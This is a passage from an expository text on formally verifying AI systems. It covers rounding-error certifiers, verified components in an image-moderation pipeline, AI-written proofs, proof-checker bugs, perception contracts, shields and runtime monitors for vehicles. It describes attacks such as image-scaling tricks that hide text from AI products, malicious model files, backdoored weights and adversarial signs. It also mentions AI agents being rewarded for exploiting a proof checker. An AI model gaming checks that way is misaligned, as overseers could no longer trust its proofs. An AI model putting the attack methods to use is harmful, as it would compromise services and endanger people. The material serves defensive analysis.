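Murray calculates the rounding limits layer by layer, from the network's input to its output. Each layer can increase the error it receives, and it adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the format, because the formulas for rounding errors would then fail. The error formula for a layer's sums holds for any order of additions, which addresses the problem that Szász and colleagues exploited. However, Murray's machine-checked proof assumes one fixed order.

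The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the networks with large biases. On ordinary networks, it also rejects some answers that the old one accepted. Before deployment, a developer can get some of these answers certified by also running the network in double precision and measuring how far the two runs differ, which gives tighter limits than assuming the worst case in every layer.

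| Test images | Certified and correct, assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Using measurements as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images have more values. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, which is about 200 times ε for a CIFAR-10 image. For handwritten characters, the norm is 35 times ε, and a network with the same hidden layers lost only about one percentage point of its certified images. In 16-bit floating point, the allowance for rounding error is so large that the certifier accepts no images.

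Murray also computed L much faster by running Gram iteration in double precision and adding a bound on its rounding errors to the result. For CIFAR-10, this took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours.

Murray proved his theory in Rocq, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms, but the certifier he tested is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. On the three image networks, the part that assumes real arithmetic gives exactly the same results as Tobler and colleagues' verified program. There is no verified program to compare with for the rounding allowance, and Murray relies on careful reading of the code. The code could still contain a mistake like the mishandling of ties in Leino's code.

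Murray used AI tools to help write both the Rocq proofs and the Python code. Rocq checks a proof regardless of who wrote it, but a person still has to check that the definitions and theorems express the intended property. The Python code has no independent check like Rocq's.

The software that runs the network also has to follow the arithmetic rules that the theory assumes. The machine-learning library TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, so Murray ran his networks with a simple routine whose behaviour he had tested. He extends the theory on paper to cover this replacement, but has not checked the extension in Rocq. The theory still does not cover specialised hardware that combines several operations into one.

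## What verified software excludes at each stage of an AI pipeline

Tobler and colleagues could guarantee robustness because they wrote it into their certifier's specification. Most of the software around a neural network serves other purposes, and proofs about it rule out other attacks.

Suppose an online marketplace runs every uploaded photograph through a network that gives a score between 0 and 1 for "weapon", and rejects photographs that score above 0.5. A seller wants to advertise a gun. The photograph first passes through a file decoder and a resizing routine. A tensor library, which does the matrix arithmetic, then runs the network with the weights from a model file, and a last piece of code turns the score into a decision. Each stage could have a proof:

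| Stage | Provable property | Attack it excludes | Attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| File decoding | The decoder stays within its memory and returns the pixels that the file format prescribes | An image file that takes over the server | An adversarial image in a valid file |
| Resizing | Every output pixel follows the scaling formula | Memory errors and wrong pixels | A second image that appears only after scaling |
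| Loading the model file | The loader stays within its memory, runs no code from the file and accepts only signed files | A model file that takes over the server, or swapped weights | Signed weights that are fragile or contain a backdoor |
| Tensor library and compiler | The machine code does the network's arithmetic within a stated rounding error | Wrong results from a faulty routine or compiler | Inputs for which the right arithmetic gives the wrong class |
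| Operating system | No program changes another's memory without permission | A hijacked decoder that alters the weights | Harmful data sent through permitted channels |
| Inference | The reported score is the approved network's output for this input | A provider that runs a different network or changes the score | Adversarial inputs to the approved network |
| Post-processing | The service publishes an image only if its score is at most 0.5 | Malformed scores that slip past the check | A gun that scores 0.4 |

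### From the uploaded file to the network's input

The decoder is the first program to handle data that the seller controls. A PNG file records the image's width and height and contains the compressed pixels. If a decoder uses a false size without checking it, it can write past the end of its buffer, and an attacker can sometimes use that write to take control of the machine. In August 2025, Apple fixed an out-of-bounds write (CVE-2025-43300) in ImageIO, the component that reads images on its devices, and said it knew of a report that attackers had already used the flaw against specific people. A proof of memory safety would exclude this kind of attack.

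A proof of functional correctness also guarantees that the decoder returns exactly the pixels the file encodes. PNG can encode any image, including an adversarial one, so a correct decoder preserves an adversarial change of eight brightness steps.

The resizing routine can be correct and still hand the seller a way in. Say the photograph measures 1,120 × 1,120 pixels and the network takes 224 × 224. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, divides the photograph into blocks of 5 × 5 pixels and copies the middle pixel of each:

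out[i][j] = in[5i + 2][5j + 2]

The output depends on only 50,176 of the 1,254,400 pixels, or 4%. The seller takes a photograph of the gun and replaces those pixels with a small picture of a teapot. A buyer looking at the full-sized photograph sees a gun under a regular pattern of faint dots, but the network receives only the teapot. The routine follows its formula exactly, so a proof of functional correctness would not prevent this. Nor would a more robust network, because the network correctly classifies the image it receives.

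A formula that sets each output pixel to the average of its block prevents this attack. Changing one pixel in 25 then moves the average by at most 0.04, which is far too little to hide a teapot but may still be enough for an adversarial change. Where the photograph is mid-grey, the average can move by 0.02, the size of change at which weight file A from the earlier example first fails.

Attackers can also use scaling to hide text. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated images containing instructions that became legible only after downscaling, and used them against several of Google's AI products. It recommended, among other things, showing users the image that the model receives.

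### The model file

Somebody at the marketplace probably downloaded all or part of the network. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has traditionally stored models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. One kind of instruction calls a function named in the file, so loading a malicious model can run any command on the server.

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` option is supposed to prevent a model file from running commands by restricting what the file may do. According to the official record CVE-2025-32434, a model file could still run commands with this option on in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

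The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, uses the GGUF format, which holds data and no instructions. In 2025, llama.cpp had a different flaw (CVE-2025-53630). An integer overflow in the function that reads GGUF files could lead to reads and writes outside the program's heap, the region it takes memory from as it runs. In such bugs, a size calculation typically wraps around to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory for the data that follows.

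A proof of memory safety for the loader would have excluded the llama.cpp flaw but not necessarily the one in PyTorch, because a file can make Python call a function without any invalid memory access. To exclude that attack, the specification must also require that loading a file never calls a function outside a fixed list.

A digital signature separately lets the loader check that the file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different contents, and signs it with a private key. The loader recomputes the hash and checks the signature before parsing anything else, so a file the publisher did not sign never reaches the parser. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the network is safe to use. The publisher could sign weight file A, or one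 of the backdoored networks that Zombori and colleagues built, and the check would succeed.

### Machine code and isolation

The tensor library and the compiler determine whether the machine carries out the arithmetic the model file specifies. Kellison and colleagues' theorems about matrix routines cover a small part of such a library, and CompCert can extend a proof about C code to the assembly it generates. Compiler proofs are becoming easier to produce. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean, another proof assistant, in six weeks. However, CompCert does not generate code for graphics processors, which run most large networks.

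Isolation limits the damage when an unverified program fails. The seL4 kernel, the small core of an operating system, divides memory and processor time among other programs. Each program holds *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens for the memory and communication channels it may use. The proofs show that the kernel's code follows its specification and that, in a suitable configuration, no program can change memory without a write capability for it.

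The marketplace could therefore permit the decoder only to read the uploaded file and write the decoded pixels. If the seller then hijacks the decoder, they can control the pixels that reach the network, as they already could, but they cannot directly change the weights or the final decision.

The seL4 project states that its proofs assume the hardware behaves as specified and that the boot code and some hand-written assembly code are correct. They also assume that devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, are trustworthy or confined by separate hardware. A graphics processor is such a device, so the trusted base of an AI server may have to include it and its driver. The proofs also don't cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes.

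### Inference and the decision that follows

If the marketplace rents its network from a provider, it cannot see which network produced a score. The provider might save money by running a smaller one. A cryptographic proof of inference excludes this. The provider first publishes a *commitment* C, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each image x, it then returns the score y with a proof of the following statement:

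there are weights W with commitment C, and the network with weights W gives y for the input x.

To produce the proof, the provider's software rewrites the calculation as a large system of equations and uses random challenges to condense it into a short check. If any step was wrong, the check has only a negligible chance of passing. The marketplace does not have to repeat the calculation, and in *zero-knowledge* versions it learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

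These proofs also have a trusted base. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a system for commercial language models, lists the parts of its argument that no proof assistant has checked. One is the link between the program that builds the equations and the abstract system in the paper's theorems. Another is how rounding errors spread through a calculation. For this, the paper relies on tests of 392,928 blocks on one generation of Nvidia graphics processors and 3.81 million blocks and rows on a newer one.

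The statement above does not require y to be a sensible answer. If a provider runs weight file A on the altered grey image, it can honestly prove that the class is 0. Lagrange Labs, which sells proofs of inference, says its product ensures that "outputs reflect authorized models and unaltered data", and recommends it for settings in which adversaries manipulate data and exploit weaknesses in AI. The first half of that description fairly summarizes what such a proof establishes. The recommendation holds for an adversary who swaps an image in transit, but not for one who puts a sticker on a vehicle, because the camera's unaltered image then contains the sticker.

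Once the marketplace has a score, a few lines of code decide what happens to the photograph:

```c
if (score > 0.5)
  reject(image);
else
  publish(image);
```

Even this simple code contains a bug. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0, and the test `score > 0.5` is false when the score is NaN, so the code publishes any image whose score is NaN. A verifier asked to prove that the code publishes only images with a score of at most 0.5 would find the bug, because `score <= 0.5` is also false for NaN. Changing the code to publish only when `score <= 0.5` is true fixes it. The fixed code still publishes an image of a gun with a score of 0.4, because it relies on the network's score. Verified controllers and permission checks on AI agents similarly depend on the information they receive.

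### Bit flips below the level of the proof

All these proofs assume that memory keeps what a program stores in it. *Rowhammer* attacks break this assumption by reading certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated such an attack, GPUHammer, on the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. A single flipped bit in a network's weights could reduce its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. The attacker's program must run on the same graphics card as the network, so the threat mainly concerns shared machines.

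One bit can matter this much because it can change a floating-point number's exponent. In 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01 multiplies it by 2¹⁶, to about 655. If this happens to one positive weight in file A, the classifier returns class 1 for every image in which the corresponding pixel has a brightness of at least 2 out of 255, because the other 999 weights can no longer outweigh the changed one.

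The code of `classify` is unchanged, but its theorem no longer applies, because the precondition requires weights between −1 and 1 and the altered weight is outside that range. A signature check done before the attack would miss the bit flip. A proof of inference would catch it, because the altered weights no longer match the commitment. The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair a single flip. Error correction uses some of the card's memory and slows the card down a little.

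### Proofs written by AI agents

Until recently, cost was the main reason to leave most of this software unverified. AI agents have changed that, and one of their first large results concerns a component that the marketplace needs. PNG files store their pixels in the zlib compression format, and in 2026 ten AI agents wrote and verified an implementation of zlib in Lean, called lean-zip. One of its main theorems is:

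for all data smaller than 1 GB and all compression levels: decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

On its own, this guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would write a malformed file by hand.

A blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code had been verified, then had an AI agent attack it. The agent relied mainly on *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory error in the application code, but they found two faults in code that the proofs did not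 cover.

One fault was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. Nobody had written any theorems about this code, which takes a compressed file's size from the archive's header without checking it against the actual file. A 156-byte archive whose header lists a size of several exabytes makes the program request that much memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the caller may write far more. This buffer overflow was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

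The post compares this pattern with a 2011 study of compilers, in which testers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. An attacker who knows which parts are unverified will look for flaws in those parts first.

Google DeepMind reduced the trusted base further in a project it announced in November 2026. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messenger "down to machine instructions". The proofs cover the compiled program for Arm processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents first wrote formal definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, then produced about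 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million lines connecting the binary to it. The summary of DeepMind's announcement gives a lower total of over three million lines.

The properties include confidentiality, authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after an attacker temporarily compromises a device. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved each faulty version insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications are strong enough to be useful, since the faulty versions did not meet them.

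The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptographic routines are correct, and they do not cover the whole Signal app. According to Tom's Hardware, they probably would not detect extra code in the app that copied messages before encryption.

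Google has not disclosed what the project cost. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), which describes a similar project, estimates a few dollars per line of Rust code, with large differences between algorithms and models. The agents in that project produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. At a few dollars per line of code, verifying a 10,000-line image decoder might cost tens of thousands of dollars. This is a rough guess, because cryptographic code has unusually precise standards to verify against.

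DeepMind's researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. Developers can derive a specification for an image decoder from its published file format. Making proofs easier to produce does not provide a specification for recognising a weapon, which is as hard to define in terms of pixels as a pedestrian.

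### Errors in specifications and proof checkers

A buyer of "formally verified" software also has to ask whether anyone ran the proofs. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, by the security consultancy Symbolic Software, examines libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. One decompression function's formal specification used the wrong rounding constant, so in one case the specified result for 0 was 832, where the official standard requires 0. The program itself was correct. Running the proof check to completion should have exposed the mismatch, but the project's build settings accepted the module without checking its proof.

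Another module contained a lemma that 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. The documentation listed this module as fully verified, but the default settings skipped its proofs too.

Symbolic Software's tone reflects its public dispute with Cryspen, but it identifies the exact lines in open-source code. Cryspen does not skip proofs in every project. Its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs for Signal's post-quantum code that run automatically and flag changes that break them.

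The proof checker can also be wrong. On 2 August 2026, Brossard (2026) reported to the oss-security mailing list that Lean had accepted a proof of 0 = 1 (*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). The fault was in the kernel, the small core that checks every proof. In Lean, a structure bundles several values together and a projection picks one of them out. In certain nested definitions, the kernel did not check that a projection belonged to the structure it was applied to. An attacker could make the kernel treat a value of one type as a value of another by combining this gap with two expressions built to have the same hash.

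Every statement follows from 0 = 1, including "this decoder is memory-safe". The first public exploit, posted on 25 July, was presented as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Another programmer traced the exploit to the kernel on 28 July, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day. The bug affected all versions of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0.

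Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This sensible precaution failed here because Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the false disproof.

Lean proofs written in good faith still have value, because exploiting the flaw requires running malicious code inside Lean, for example through an imported package, and engineering the hash collision. An ordinary mistake in a proof is very unlikely to do this. Brossard recommends rechecking existing proofs with the repaired kernel. The risk is greater for proofs by AI agents, since training that rewards an agent for every accepted proof also rewards it for exploiting the checker. De Moura expects more such cases because AI systems are good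 at finding these bugs.

One response is to shrink the part that must be trusted. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of automatic solvers. The solver must supply a certificate recording its reasoning, which a much smaller program checks, so an error in the solver cannot produce a false proof. For the Rust packages in the evaluation, this removed the solver z3 from the trusted base of Verus, a verifier for Rust. The trusted base still includes proof kernels, compilers, a few parsers and the specifications.

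### What is left for the seller

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the decoder or the model loader may gain control of the server. They could then publish any photograph, copy the weights, read other customers' data or change the decisions on their listings. Verified components and isolation can block these attacks if their assumptions hold. Signatures and proofs of inference make it much harder to replace the network unnoticed.

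An adversarial photograph gives the seller much less. It gets one advertisement published, and the seller may need a new photograph for the next gun. Without access to the weights, the seller has to train a substitute network and hope that an attack on it also works on the marketplace's network, or submit many variants, which the marketplace can count and limit. The seller may still succeed, because the attack only requires a photograph of a gun that the approved network, running exactly as intended, scores at 0.5 or less.

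## Temporal-logic guarantees for systems that depend on a network's output

The marketplace's final `if` statement can obey its rule on every run and still publish a photograph of a gun, because the rule mentions the score and not the gun. A verified brake controller has the same weakness. Suppose the designers of the driver-assistance camera want the whole car to satisfy

G(pedestrian implies F≤0.5 brake)

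where "pedestrian" means that a person is in the car's path. F≤0.5 is F with a deadline, so the brakes must come on within half a second. The controller never receives an image. A neural network, the detector, processes the images and sends the controller a yes-or-no signal. The programmers of the controller can therefore only prove

G(report implies F≤0.5 brake)

where "report" means that the detector signals a pedestrian. The controller is a small program with a clock and a few inputs, and a model checker can cover every possible sequence of reports. But the second formula implies the first only if the detector reports every pedestrian in time, and that is a claim about the network.

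The detector reports a pedestrian "in time" only if its delay and the controller's delay add up to at most half a second. If the controller may use the whole half-second, the detector has to report each pedestrian the instant they step out. A workable design divides the time between them. For example, if the controller reads the detector's signal 20 times a second and then needs at most 0.05 s to apply the brakes, it brakes within 0.1 s of any report, which leaves the detector 0.4 s.

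### A run in which the controller does nothing wrong

The car is travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and full braking slows it by 7 m/s every second, so it needs 14 m to stop. A pedestrian steps out 35 m ahead. If the brakes come on 0.5 s later, the car travels 7 m before braking and stops 14 m short of the pedestrian.

Suppose someone puts up a roadside sign whose pattern makes the detector miss people for the two seconds that the sign is in view. The sign changes one patch of the image by a large amount, so a proof of robustness to small changes in every pixel does not cover it.

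| Time | Distance to pedestrian | Detector reports | Brakes | The rule for the whole car | The controller's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35 m | nothing | off | brakes due by 0.5 s | nothing due |
| 0.5 s | 28 m | nothing | off | broken | nothing due |
| 2.0 s | 7 m | a pedestrian | off | broken | brakes due by 2.1 s |
| 2.1 s | 5.6 m | a pedestrian | on | broken | obeyed |
| 2.55 s | 0 m | a pedestrian | on | broken | obeyed |

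The car hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. The network does not report the pedestrian for the first two seconds, so the controller's rule does not require braking during that time. Once the report arrives, the controller brakes by the deadline. If the sign had stayed in the picture until the impact, the controller would never have braked and would still have satisfied its rule.

### Assuming something about the detector

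Engineers call the piece-by-piece verification of a large system *assume-guarantee reasoning*. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes this approach for systems that contain neural networks. In its simplest form, with an assumption A and a property P, the rule is:

the controller satisfies "A implies P"
the detector satisfies A
therefore the two together satisfy P

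For the car, P is the rule for the whole car and A is G(pedestrian implies F≤0.4 report). The first line is easy to prove because, whenever a pedestrian is in the path, A guarantees a report within 0.4 s and the controller brakes at most 0.1 s later. The second line has no proof because nobody can express "pedestrian" as a condition on the pixels the detector receives.

Working out A is still useful because designers can learn from it how good the detector has to be. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) automates this step. Its method analyses the system without the perception network and computes the *weakest* assumption about the network's output sequences under which the system is safe. This assumption rules out no network that would be safe in that system.

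The braking example shows why a hand-picked deadline can be a poor assumption. Suppose the goal is to avoid hitting anyone. If a pedestrian steps out 35 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s, the vehicle must start braking in less than 1.5 s, which leaves the detector almost 1.4 s. At 20 m, the detector has only 0.33 s. The 0.4 s deadline therefore rejects detectors that would be safe at long range and accepts some that would be too slow at short range. The weakest assumption that ensures safety is a deadline that depends on the distance.

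### Perception contracts and error bounds

For a network that estimates a quantity, such as the car's position in its lane, the assumption can be a bound on the error. A *perception contract* generalises this idea. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), it is a simpler description that allows every output the real network produces, at least in some part of the relevant environment. Engineers then prove the vehicle safe for every output the contract allows.

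Suppose a car can drift up to 0.9 m either side of the lane's centre before it crosses a line. Let d be its true offset from the centre. At each step, the controller steers the car back by half the offset that the network estimates:

next d = d − ½ × estimate

If the estimate differs from d by at most e, the next offset is at most ½|d| + ½e. With e = 0.9, a car that starts within 0.9 m of the centre is still within 0.9 m after the step, so by induction it never leaves the lane. Even a very inaccurate network is good enough here. With e = 1 the proof fails, because a car at 0.9 m with an estimate of −0.1 m moves to 0.95 m.

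*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies such contracts to aircraft that land using cameras. It contrasts them with earlier work by Dean and colleagues, which gave guarantees for camera-based control under simple perception noise, and with an analysis of automated landing that gives strong guarantees but needs an expert to model the perception system for each application.

Someone still has to show that the real network satisfies the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes contracts built from data, which support proofs that a car stays in its lane. But the researchers check whether the network satisfies the contract only on recorded inputs and outputs, because the network and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex for a proof.

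### What a measured probability covers

Measurements of this kind can put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If 10,000 independent test images contain no violation of the contract, the violation rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three.

Safety targets for whole systems require much more data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of a system that should operate correctly for the next 100 days with a probability above 99%, and calls for ways to derive such claims from tests and proofs of the system's parts. A car that meets 20 pedestrians a day would meet 2,000 in 100 days, so to meet the target it could fail in at most about one encounter in 200,000. By the same statistical rule, showing this would take about 600,000 test encounters without a failure.

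The number does not hold against an adversary, however large the test is, because the calculation assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images, but an attacker looks for images on which the network fails. If an image would turn up by chance only once in a billion drives, an attacker can still put it on a sign tomorrow. Weight file A showed the same gap between random noise and a deliberate attack.

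A single sign also makes the detector fail in consecutive images. If the detector missed a pedestrian in 1% of images, independently each time, the chance of missing four in a row would be one in 100 million. But the sign is in all four images, so the detector misses the pedestrian in all of them. Similarly, false lane markings could make the lane-keeping network estimate that a car in the exact centre of the lane is 2 m off centre. The controller would then steer the car 1 m to the side and out of the lane, even though the theorem about the controller is correct.

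### Networks used as controllers

The problem is easier when a network chooses the steering or braking command and receives physical quantities instead of images, as in ACAS Xu. The verifier then has to analyze a closed loop, in which the network's command changes the vehicle's state and the new state becomes the network's next input.

*Reachability analysis* checks whether a vehicle controlled by a neural network could reach an unsafe state. Starting from every state the vehicle may begin in, the tool computes a set containing every command the network could give, then a set containing every state the vehicle could be in when the network next acts. It repeats these steps for the period analysed. If none of the sets of vehicle states contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. The sets are usually larger than necessary, and the excess can grow at each step until the result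 is useless.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares tools for this task. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, which is close to the braking example, a car follows another at about 30 m/s, starting between 79 and 100 m behind it, and the car in front suddenly slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The tools have to prove that for five seconds the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved this, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

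Some benchmarks have several versions, such as different controllers for the same task, and each tool attempted a different selection:

| Tool | Versions attempted | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The row for immrax follows the results table, which lists two violations. The accompanying text describes one of them, on a task about controlling a rigid body's attitude, as a proof.

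Finding violations is also useful. In a simplified model of a collision-avoidance system, nine small networks give a pilot instructions to climb or descend. Assuming the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, verification tools proved that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over ten one-second steps for two of the four initial rates of descent, and found violations for the other two. Assuming the least favourable choice, the requirement held only for the slowest initial descent.

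How a controller is trained affects how easy it is to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinarily trained network but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states at a time. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second network.

Two benchmarks remain open in their original form: a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with a nonlinear safety rule, and a pole balanced on a cart by a controller that acts 50 times a second. CORA's proof for the pole covers starting ranges only 40% as wide as the benchmark's. Sasaki and colleagues report that the verdicts hardly changed from 2025, though JuliaReach became considerably faster on some tasks.

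A proof of this kind also depends on how the model represents the control loop. Three tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within its limits, but a fourth, immrax, found a violation. The first three modelled a controller that updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it in between. Because immrax cannot represent this behaviour, it analysed a controller that reacts continuously, and that version exceeds the limits.

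The networks in these benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, whereas a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. More importantly, the controllers receive the true physical state. The network in the car-following benchmark gets the exact gap to the car in front, so it has no camera for an attacker to fool. An engineer could repeat the analysis with a sensor error of, for example, up to 2 m added to the model. A successful proof would then cover any attack that shifts the reading by less than that. A sign that makes the other car disappear from a camera's output would be far outside the bound.

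### Shields that override the network

A *shield* is a small program that checks each of the network's commands before the vehicle carries it out, letting safe commands through and replacing unsafe ones. An engineer can use a shield without proving anything about the network.

Suppose a network controls the acceleration of the car from the braking example, and there is a stationary obstacle d metres ahead. At speed v, full braking stops the car in v²/14 metres. Every 0.1 s, the shield calculates the distance d′ and the speed v′ that the network's command would lead to, and applies this rule:

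if d′ ≥ v′²/14, carry out the command; otherwise, brake fully

If the obstacle is 20 m ahead and the car is travelling at 14 m/s, a command to hold the speed leaves 18.6 m, which is more than the 14 m the car needs to stop, so the shield allows it. If the obstacle is 15 m ahead, the same command would leave only 13.6 m, so the shield brakes instead.

If the car starts with enough room to stop, it never hits the obstacle, because every command it carries out preserves the invariant d ≥ v²/14. Commands that the shield lets through preserve it by definition. Full braking preserves it because the car's stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the car covers while braking. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it holds for any sequence of commands, including those an attacker provokes with adversarial inputs. The shield doesn't make the network robust, but it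 prevents the network's mistakes from causing a collision with this one obstacle.

The proof assumes that d is the true distance. If a separate distance sensor measures d, the roadside sign has no effect on the shield. But if d comes from the camera's detector, neither the network nor the shield registers the obstacle while the sign is in the picture. The shield approves every command until the sign leaves the picture, and only then brakes. At that point the car has 7 m left and needs 14 m to stop.

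Reading a second sensor is an improvement, since the attacker now has to fool both. The shield can also allow for a bounded sensor error by subtracting the bound from d. But a distance sensor usually detects that something is ahead without identifying it, so the car may also brake hard for an empty cardboard box. Distinguishing the box from a real hazard was the network's job, and a shield that relies on the network's classification to avoid needless stops becomes vulnerable to the sign again.

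### Monitors that watch the assumptions

A *monitor* checks while the system runs whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold, and can trigger a fallback such as braking if they do not. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia and colleagues, recommends designing for monitoring from the start, by looking for assumptions that are sufficient for the proof and that the vehicle can check efficiently. The weakest such assumption would be ideal, but they accept that a stronger one may be necessary because it is easier to monitor or to explain to a human operator. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest using the assumptions they compute as monitors for a network in operation.

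Some assumptions are easy to monitor. If the detector reports a pedestrian 20 m ahead and an empty road a tenth of a second later, something is wrong, because a pedestrian cannot disappear that quickly. A monitor that compares successive outputs would detect this and could slow the car down.

The assumption in the braking example is harder to monitor. To check that the detector reports every pedestrian, the monitor would have to identify the pedestrians the detector missed. If it had only the same images, it would have to be a better detector, and it might be vulnerable to adversarial inputs of its own. The sign in the example suppresses the pedestrian from the first image onwards, so the detector's outputs describe an empty street and nothing in their sequence looks suspicious. Like the shield, the monitor needs data that the attacker has not already falsified.

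### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend mathematical guarantees far beyond single vehicles. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs are the only way to keep very capable AI under control. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification in that model.

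This division into system, environment and specification is the one Seshia and colleagues use, but the environment is much larger. In the braking example, the specification is short and the controller is easy to verify. The world model is the difficult part because it has to include the images the camera would record for every pedestrian, in every kind of weather, next to every possible sign. If it includes the harmful sign, the property is false, and a verifier can at best return the sign as a counterexample. If it omits the sign, a proof may succeed but will not apply to a street where someone has put one up.

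In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in general terms. He maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing programs against stated properties, and says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim. He says of the three-part scheme, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Its defenders still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats matter and why a system would or would not be vulnerable to them.

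He also considers the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond what any verifier can handle. He dismisses proofs as irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. The first point fits the results from ARCH-COMP, where the networks have at most a thousand neurons. The second goes too far, since in Murray's experiments rounding became a practical problem only when an attacker had manipulated the weights.

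Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues from existing engineering. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check its onboard software for internal errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that the computer would survive a short circuit. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. He adds that self-driving cars have attracted a lot of money and attention, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

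Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to come with a proof that their products are safe. Dickson also objects that this would require a world model able to predict the effect of an unknown virus. That would mean simulating a human body for years, starting from detailed measurements of it, when one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. Even with a valid proof, a buyer could not easily check that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes.

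The DNA example is partly a dispute about the specification. Some proposals are narrower than "harmless to humans"; Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can check every order against the list, and proving that it does so requires no biology. An attacker would then look for a dangerous sequence that is not on the list, much as the seller in the marketplace looks for a photograph that the network scores below 0.5.

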